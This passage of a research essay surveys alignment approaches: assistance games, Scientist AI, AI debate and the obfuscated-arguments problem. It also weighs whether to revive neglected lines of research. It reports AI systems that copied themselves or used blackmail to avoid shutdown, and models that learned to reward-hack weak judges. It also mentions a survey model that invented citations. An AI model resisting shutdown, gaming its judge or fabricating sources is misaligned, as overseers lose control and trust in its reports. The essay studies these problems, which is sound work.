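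This is good evidence against the claim that assistance games can't work beyond toy problems. However, the researchers didn't include RLHF itself in the comparison because they found it hard to apply in this setting. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. During training, the computer compared each block with the true plan, so it always received the correct reward, but nobody can write down a complete plan of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

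Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could use the approach for language models. One model would simulate a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They argue that the judge would be hard to fool because it would have access to the task and be as capable as the assistant. But a judge that makes mistakes would bring back part of RLHF's problem, because the assistant can learn to exploit those mistakes.

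### AI that answers questions but does not act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for overlooking a safer kind of AI. He suggested building tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a route, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Philosophers were discussing a similar idea, an AI called an oracle that only answers questions.

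Yudkowsky replied that this would not remove the danger. A system needs some standard for ranking plans to find a good one, and people may carry out its advice without understanding what will follow. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition will push developers towards agents even if tools are safer, because agents can act without waiting for a person to approve each step and can learn more by choosing their own data and experiments.

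No experiment settled this dispute. AI companies later built agents, as Branwen had predicted. This shows that the economic argument was sound, but not that tools would have been unsafe.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, returned to the idea in 2025 with a proposal called Scientist AI. He presented a safety argument for it that December in *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025). He pointed to experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves to avoid replacement or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He argued that a system needs both the ability and the intention to do such things, and that future systems will certainly have the ability, so he wants to build one with no intentions.

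Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate the probability of a statement given the evidence, as Bayes's rule prescribes. Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person might, and that text mixes facts with opinions, lies and persuasion. Scientist AI could answer questions about what is true or about what someone would say, and users who wanted to know about the world would ask the first kind.

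Such a predictor could also supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold would be difficult. If it were one in a million, and agents took ten million actions with estimated risks just below it, people should expect about ten to cause harm.

Bengio's argument that the predictor would not become an agent by itself begins with a measure of agency. Reaching a difficult goal takes many coordinated actions, which a system is very unlikely to hit upon by chance. If a task needs N good actions in a row, and a random action is good enough with probability q, then

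probability of success by chance = qᴺ

agency score = −log₂(qᴺ)

For the game of Go, Bengio takes N as about 100 and q as about 0.01, which gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and a score of about 664. Deliberately harming many people against their will would take far more coordinated actions, so predictors capable of it by accident must be extremely rare.

Rarity alone doesn't make the system safe, because training is a search that can find very rare programs. Programs that play Go well are also extremely rare among all possible programs, yet developers have trained several. Bengio accepts this, so the argument depends on how he would train the system. It would learn only to fit a fixed set of past data. It would never try actions and receive rewards for the results, and its predictions would not depend on their possible effects. But predictions can affect events. If an AI that people trust predicts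 that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Bengio's argument assumes that developers can deal with such cases.

He also argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system would not lie when it was highly confident. This describes what happens in the limit, but real systems have limited data. Resolution, which includes Scientist AI among the methods it proposes to study, points out that researchers have proved similar guarantees for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Using the predictor as a guard also poses a practical difficulty, because an agent that keeps proposing actions until one gets through will tend to find those whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

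Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, and in December 2025 it was recruiting researchers and engineers. At the tutorial he presented a theoretical argument, without test results from a working system. The argument answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't have to rank plans. It also suggests a reply to Branwen, because companies could keep their agents and add the predictor as a safeguard. It is unclear whether they would accept the cost and delay.

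### Debate between AI systems

While at OpenAI in 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could help a person judge questions too hard to judge alone. One system gives an answer, the other argues against it, and the person decides which one won. Training then rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so both systems would learn to be honest.

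The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument. Suppose Alice, one of the AI systems, gives a calculation with 1,024 steps, and Bob, the other, says the result is wrong. Alice states her result at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains the mistake, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue. After ten rounds only one step remains, and the judge checks it. Irving and his colleagues proved that debates of this kind let a judge with limited computing power decide problems far beyond what the judge could solve alone. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake.

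Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate at OpenAI with people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one remained, which she reported in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. The honest debater is sure that the argument is flawed but can't say where, and so looks like the loser.

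If Bob doesn't know where the mistake is in the 1,024-step calculation, he has to guess which half contains it. He has an even chance of guessing correctly in each of the ten rounds, so he reaches the faulty step in only one of every 1,024 debates on average. The rest of the time, the judge sees a correct step and sides with Alice. Judges can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments, and a dishonest Bob can always claim that there is a flaw somewhere.

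This was a serious setback for the theory, but researchers never abandoned debate. Several groups ran experiments with people and language models between 2022 and 2024, with mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but was less reliable without that advantage. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras also found a version in which an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form a person could check, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

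### Making the other side find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different solution. Alice, the prover, divides a problem into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, rather than Bob having to find the flaw in her argument as in the original version.

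If Alice's argument has a hidden mistake, Bob can express his suspicion by assigning low probabilities to many of her claims. To beat him, Alice must show that a particular estimate is wrong. If she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't do this reliably, so obfuscation no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has.

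The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 100 of Alice's claims are true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. Alice can hardly dispute such small doubts, but if they are independent, the chance that all 100 claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which makes her conclusion look improbable.

An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if she can find what the researchers call a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly. For example, a programmer might support a claim about some software with 100 tests, only 80 of which need to be reliable, so a 1% doubt about each test hardly matters. The protocol rejects a correct answer if every efficient argument for it is unstable. This errs on the side of caution, but the protocol's usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable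 arguments, which the theorem does not show.

In a version of their paper dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier draft had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of them found and corrected the error.

Irving is a co-author, but he does not consider the problem solved. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026) for 80,000 Hours, he explained how Barnes had discovered obfuscated arguments, then said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that the same difficulty could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

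### Does debate work in practice?

Google DeepMind has tested whether training with debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Only the researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

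In the ordinary method, the model gives a solution and the judge decides whether it is correct. In the debate version, the same model also acts as a critic and argues against the solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

Without the critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to persuade the judge. With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learned. Debate raised the best accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The greater benefit is that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, which matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

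However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long responses. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which sometimes prevented it from explaining a mistake properly. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the wider safety case for debate depends on a trustworthy reward and also on assumptions about where training ends up and about obfuscated arguments.

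Debate was originally meant to support human judgement, so it should also help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 participants, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of a more capable AI model, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For comparison, some participants heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers.

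| Judge | What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with weighted votes | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, while a single adviser did not. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor score for a method meant to supervise powerful AI. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had learned something more general.

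As a judge, GPT-5.2 was more accurate after the debate, and the improvement was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate, though the decline fell just short of significance. Both models were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. Still, developers who want to replace human judges with AI can't assume that debate will make the AI judges more accurate.

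Neither study tested conditions close to those in which Barnes's honest debaters lost. Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to 150 words, and Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. An obfuscated argument must have many parts to hide a flaw, so these short debates provide little evidence about whether AI systems would learn to use such arguments.

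## Does Chang's argument apply to AI safety research?

None of these four approaches disappeared as completely as phlogiston did. If Chang's argument applies to AI safety, it applies mainly to lines of research that only a few people still work on.

The clearest attempt to use Chang's ideas in this field comes from Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In a post on phlogiston, he argued that Lavoisier's followers should have built phlogiston theory's insights into their own theory, and that they delayed the understanding of energy and electrons by decades. Readers objected that phlogiston explained the properties of metals only by restating them, and that a substance that could equally be energy or electrons predicts very little. But Shimi's case for pluralism in alignment relies more on Chang's history of nineteenth-century chemistry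 and does not depend on phlogiston.

### Four levels of pluralism

Shimi thinks the value of pluralism depends on what researchers vary. He distinguishes four levels and suggests when each is useful:

| Level | What varies | When it helps | Shimi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The methods and ideas that one researcher or school uses | The evidence is thinly scattered | Archaeologists reconstructing a Maya sacrifice |
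| Approach | Attempts to solve the same version of a problem | There is useful evidence in more than one place | Rival explanations of electrolysis |
| Operationalization | Ways of making a problem concrete enough to work on | Several ways are reasonably productive | Finding the formula of water |
| Problem | The problem itself | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one | None found |

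The archaeologists had two burnt skeletons in a pit. To work out what had happened, they combined the condition of the bones, chemical traces of where the men had grown up, colonial reports, oral traditions, buildings and images. No single method would have been enough. Einstein, by contrast, did well with a narrow set of methods, because a few general principles led him to a great deal of evidence.

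The formula of water shows why people might need several versions of one problem. Water yields 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Chemists needed the formula to find the atomic weights and the atomic weights to find the formula, so they could not determine either by weighing.

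They got out of this circle by defining atoms in several ways. Some definitions relied on weights alone, and others on the volumes of gases, electrolysis, or which parts of a compound could replace one another. Each worked well for some substances. By the 1860s chemists had combined several of them and agreed on H₂O. Shimi sees a similar choice in alignment, where some researchers assume that dangerous AI will resemble today's systems and others that it will work more like a brain.

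He expects pluralism to help most at the levels of approach and operationalization, but he gives examples of fields that did well without it. Newtonian mechanics made a lot of progress with one approach, and linguists have reconstructed much of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with a single method of comparison.

These conditions are hard to apply in advance, because researchers would have to know where the evidence is before looking for it. Shimi also deliberately leaves out practical questions, such as whether a field has enough people and money. He presents the scheme as a first step and says someone still has to turn it into criteria that alignment researchers can use.

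Shimi is most doubtful about varying the problem. If researchers can choose among many problems, they will tend to pick the easier ones and avoid what his fellow researcher John Wentworth calls the hard bit. That is acceptable if the aim is to learn about the world in general, but not if people must solve one particular problem to avoid a catastrophe.

Following this warning means giving up much of what Chang values. His most secure example of a loss is the question of why metals are alike, which chemists stopped asking. Chemists in 1790 could have added to knowledge by studying that question, or the weather, even if it didn't help them explain combustion. But an alignment researcher who drops the original question for a more tractable one may produce good papers without making anyone safer. So Shimi adopts Chang's idea of several routes to one goal, but not his idea that a field should serve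 many goals.

Some researchers would deny that alignment has one hard part. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes people who see intelligence as a single capacity from people who see it as many unrelated ones. The first group looks for a unified solution to alignment, while the second expects different dangers in different settings. The second group therefore has less reason to worry about pluralism about what the problem is.

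### Productive mistakes

In April 2022 Shimi made a more hopeful argument for variety in his essay *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He began by admitting that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal. He still thought the field was making progress, because science usually advances through ideas that are partly wrong. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred system did not at first predict the planets' positions as well as the old one.

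Shimi then went through several alignment proposals, giving a doubt and a possible benefit for each. He worried that infra-Bayesianism did not address how an AI could learn human values, but he thought its mathematics suited agents that are part of the world they reason about. He wanted more people to work on all these proposals, since each angle eventually yields less new evidence. He therefore disliked the question of which alignment researcher one would most like ten copies of, since the copies would tend to notice the same things.

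Readers of the Conjecture essay raised two good objections. The first was that people who aim for variety may produce wild ideas and give up careful reasoning too early. Many great ideas looked bad at first, but so did many ideas that really were bad. The second was that the historical examples turned out to be useful for something, whereas an alignment idea has to be useful for alignment. A history of mistaken ideas that proved useful also leaves out the ones that didn't, so we can't use it to estimate how often a bad-looking idea is worth pursuing.

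Shimi has warned against carrying methods from one science to another. In another post for Conjecture, he wrote that physicists often guess that a simple function lies behind their data, and that they are often right. He thinks the guess works because many problems in physics are unusually easy in that respect, and he thinks it would fail for advanced machine learning. By that standard, the success of pluralism in electrochemistry is a reason to try it in alignment, but only weak evidence that it will work there.

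### What came of Refine

Conjecture tested part of this thinking in 2022 with Refine, a three-month paid programme that Shimi ran. The premise was that alignment needed more people working on it in more varied ways, so Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own rather than add people to established ones.

The first group scored zero out of five by that standard, according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. The participants had written about 25 posts and all said they would highly recommend the programme, but Conjecture planned no second group.

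Shimi blamed the way he had set it up. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people interested in AI safety already met, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have chosen participants more carefully and taught them earlier to look for holes in existing ideas.

Refine's five participants are too few to support a strong conclusion. If each had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵), compared with 3% if each had a 50% chance. Refine is therefore evidence that new agendas are hard to produce on demand in three months, which most people would already have expected. Because it tried to create new ideas, it is also weak evidence about reviving old ones.

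Shimi's later doubts about the goal are more relevant. He came to suspect that creating new researchers and research directions was a way of leaving the hard questions to somebody else. Other programmes were already training newcomers, and he preferred to study why alignment is difficult. People have kept looking for new ways to frame the problem, for instance at the seminar described in *AFFINE A Retrospective*.

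### Where the researchers are

Any claim that the field has neglected something depends on knowing what people work on. The most detailed recent survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025 and about 70 lines of research. For many of them it estimates the number of full-time researchers:

| Line of research | Estimated full-time researchers |
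|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: training existing models to give better outputs | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering: working out how a model computes its answers | 100–200 |
| Safeguards: filters and monitors around a finished model | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding: splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts | 50–100 |
| Control: getting useful work safely from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
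| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AI safety: using the brain's social instincts as a guide | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism | 3 |
| Agent foundations, assistance games, debate | No estimate |

These figures are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. Some people appear under several headings, so adding the figures together would count them more than once. The survey also favours work that is ready to publish, which probably makes early ideas look rarer than they are.

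Another count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the whole technical field at about 600 people, up from about 300 in 2022. Its author estimated the size of each organization from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and described the results as intuitive guesses. This total is hard to reconcile with the other count's figure of more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, unless the two counts treat company staff differently. But both would have to be badly wrong to overturn the main finding that a few lines of research have hundreds of people and many have fewer than ten.

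### The case for reopening neglected lines

The popularity of an approach is good evidence for it only if people chose it by comparing it with the others. In AI safety, they often had different reasons. Company teams that turn raw language models into usable products do most of the work on iterative alignment, and companies would pay for that work even if it had no long-term value for safety. Iterative alignment also requires capable models to train, which hardly existed when MIRI began its work on agents.

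Funding may have had a similar effect. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. Arb Research names one foundation, Coefficient Giving, as a funder of more than a dozen lines of research. The foundation also helped pay for the survey. If many researchers depend on the same funder, their agreement may partly reflect the judgement of a few grant-makers.

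The popular approaches may still be right, but another approach may have few researchers because nobody has tested it properly. Similarly, in Zollman's model, a method that nobody uses produces no new evidence. Assistance games are a fair example, since researchers dismissed them for complex tasks before anyone had found a way to train them on such tasks.

The field also keeps poor records of what it has given up. An earlier survey from 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, reported almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The 2025 edition has a "graveyard" for inactive work, but it contains only two entries and gives no reasons. Eighteenth-century chemists left better records. Anyone who wants to know why Kirwan gave up phlogiston can read his letters and the chapter-by-chapter replies to his book. Without a record of the reasons, which would take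 little effort to write down, a newcomer cannot tell an alignment idea that failed a test from one that lost its funding.

Another argument for variety is that different safety methods are less likely to fail together. Developers often plan to use several at once, so that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a shared weakness causes all their failures, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third add no protection.

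*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far seven alignment techniques share seven ways of failing. An approach with different weaknesses from the popular ones could be worth developing even if it were less effective by itself. But a neglected approach may have the same weaknesses as the popular ones. Debate and RLHF, for example, both rely on a judge that a model might learn to fool.

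OpenAI already supports some of this reasoning. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and said that the field needs more diverse work. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the grant would pay for 30 people for one year. That is small compared with the number working on iterative alignment, but ten times the number working on the learning-theoretic agenda. However, a grant for diverse research may not fund work on abandoned ideas.

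### The case against

Alignment research may be of little use until it is finished. Suppose a field has 100 researchers for five years, or 500 researcher-years, and any method needs 250 researcher-years before developers can rely on it. The field could finish two methods if it worked only on those, but if it divided its researchers equally among ten, each method would get 50 researcher-years and none would be ready. In chemistry, by contrast, half-finished work kept its value because somebody could return to it decades later.

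This argument is strongest against spreading people evenly, which hardly anyone proposes. Arb Research says that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would add about 120 people to a field of 600 in the first year. If one in ten of them joined a neglected line, such lines would gain 12 people and nobody would have to leave a popular one. The newcomers would still need supervision from experienced researchers, who are harder to find. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticizes the field for relying on a few approaches and calls for many more schools of thought, but concedes that there may not be enough time or money for them.

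Some lines of research also shrank because the people who knew them best tried them and were disappointed. MIRI's leaders judged that their private project had largely failed. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool used in sparse coding, after negative results on practical tasks. These decisions resemble Kirwan's change of mind. He had good reason to look for an experiment that would save his theory, so his failure to find one was stronger evidence against it than an opponent's criticism would have been.

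Although one team was disappointed with sparse coding, 50 to 100 people were still working on it that year, by Arb Research's estimate. This is close to the toleration Chang recommends, and it happened because several organizations could each decide what to work on. MIRI's project was largely unpublished, so other organizations could not keep it going if MIRI gave it up.

The other main objection is that a failed safety method can do harm. Kirwan's mistake about fixed air endangered nobody, but a company that wrongly believes a monitor can detect deception may release a system it would otherwise have held back. A revived method could be especially tempting if it cost little to run and had passed one impressive test.

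But this danger comes from relying on a method, not from studying it. The distinction between acceptance and pursuit matters more here than in chemistry, because researchers can investigate an unpromising idea for years without any developer depending on it. The objection also applies to popular methods. If developers rely on iterative alignment and its assumptions are wrong, many systems could fail in the same way. Arb Research lists about a dozen of these assumptions, including that models can't easily deceive people without practice. The risk of harm is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence before using any method, but it isn't a specific objection to reopening old ones.

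### The systems keep changing

Chang could repeat old experiments and expect the same phenomena, because lead burns today as it did in Priestley's laboratory. Alignment researchers, however, study systems that people are still inventing, so an approach can become useful or useless because somebody builds a different kind of AI.

Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is one approach that depended on such a change. It became a serious option when companies built models that reason in words before answering. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on it. The method depends on the words reflecting how the model reaches its answer, so it would lose much of its value if later models did most of their reasoning in another form.

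Interpretability faces a similar risk. Researchers who read or adjust a model's internal activity assume that the model runs as a particular kind of calculation on ordinary chips. A small group working on what it calls high-actuation spaces argues that these methods will not transfer if future AI runs on something different, such as hardware modelled on the brain. The group wants to describe an AI's goals in a way that does not depend on how the machine works.

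Brain-like AI safety could move in the opposite direction. Steven Byrnes, who leads this work, studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of giving future AI something similar. He has in mind a kind of learning system that nobody has invented yet. In 2022, Shimi doubted that anyone would build such a system before more conventional methods led to human-level AI. If somebody did, this research, which a handful of people work on, could suddenly become central without anyone finding a new argument for it.

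This makes it riskier to treat any decision in the field as final. If researchers drop an approach because it does not work on current systems, that reason may no longer hold in a few years. Evidence in favour of an approach can also become outdated, so a method that worked on older models still needs testing on newer ones. But the possibility of change does not justify work on every old idea. A researcher who wants to reopen one should be able to name the change that has made it more promising.

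Chang's argument about delay also applies differently to AI safety. Chemists could eventually return to the questions they had neglected, since metals remained available for study. If people build a dangerous AI before they have a method to control it, they may not get a second chance. Wrongly abandoning a method could therefore do much more harm than it did in chemistry, but spending time on a useless one also does more harm.

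### When AI does the research

Chang repeated old experiments by hand, but alignment researchers may be able to give much of the equivalent work to AI systems, particularly when a test consists of writing code, training a model and measuring the result. Researchers could then reasonably try ideas that are less likely to succeed, because each test would take less of their time.

AI already does some tasks of this kind. Arb Research describes a line of work in which 15 to 30 people build AI tools to study other AI systems. These tools can describe what parts of a model respond to, or search the model for a particular behaviour. They help researchers examine current models, but clear published examples of AI retesting a proposal that the field had set aside are hard to find.

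The survey is a modest example of AI helping people find old work. Arb Research used language models to sort through more than 3,000 links, although people made the final selection. When it asked a model to reorganize the list of research areas, the results were not very good. A reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, then found more serious errors in the entry on "neglected approaches". It listed three pieces of the company's work under titles that did not exist and cited a critique that seemed to be invented. Arb Research later corrected the entry. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the errors show how an automated search could create false records of work that few people know well enough to check.

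Making experiments easier to run would also help some proposals more than others. An AI system could rerun the Minecraft test of assistance games with different models of human behaviour and report how many blocks the assistant placed correctly. AI would help less with agent foundations, where people still have to judge the definitions. Researchers would also have to trust the AI that did the work, and part of their research is finding out whether they can trust such systems.

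### What short forecasts imply

In 2022 Shimi called 5 to 15 years a tight deadline for solving alignment. By late 2025 the leaders of some AI companies were giving earlier dates. Arb Research collected their forecasts for when AI would fully automate AI research. The earliest was mid-2027, and another ranged from 2028 to 2035. One company's leaders instead expected superintelligence by 2030.

If such forecasts are right, they count heavily against research that would take a decade to produce anything useful. MIRI gave this reason for setting agent foundations aside. Writing for Conjecture, Shimi made a similar argument about Refine. He said it might make sense to train new people and let the benefits accumulate if there were plenty of time, but he doubted this was the best use of his own time under a short deadline.

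Expecting little time before advanced AI arrives should lower the value of slow research, though not necessarily to zero. Suppose a line of work needs eight years and someone thinks there is a 25% chance of having that long. Its expected value is a quarter of what it would be with unlimited time. That may still be enough if the work takes few resources and nobody else is doing it. AI might also speed up the work, and people could prepare by stating old problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

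Short forecasts also strengthen one part of the case for reopening old ideas. Doctors took about thirty years to discover that they had been wrong to dismiss bacteria as a cause of ulcers. A field with only a few years cannot wait that long to correct a shared mistake, so it has more reason to run quick tests of neglected alternatives now, especially where an old objection depended on a weakness that newer models no longer have.
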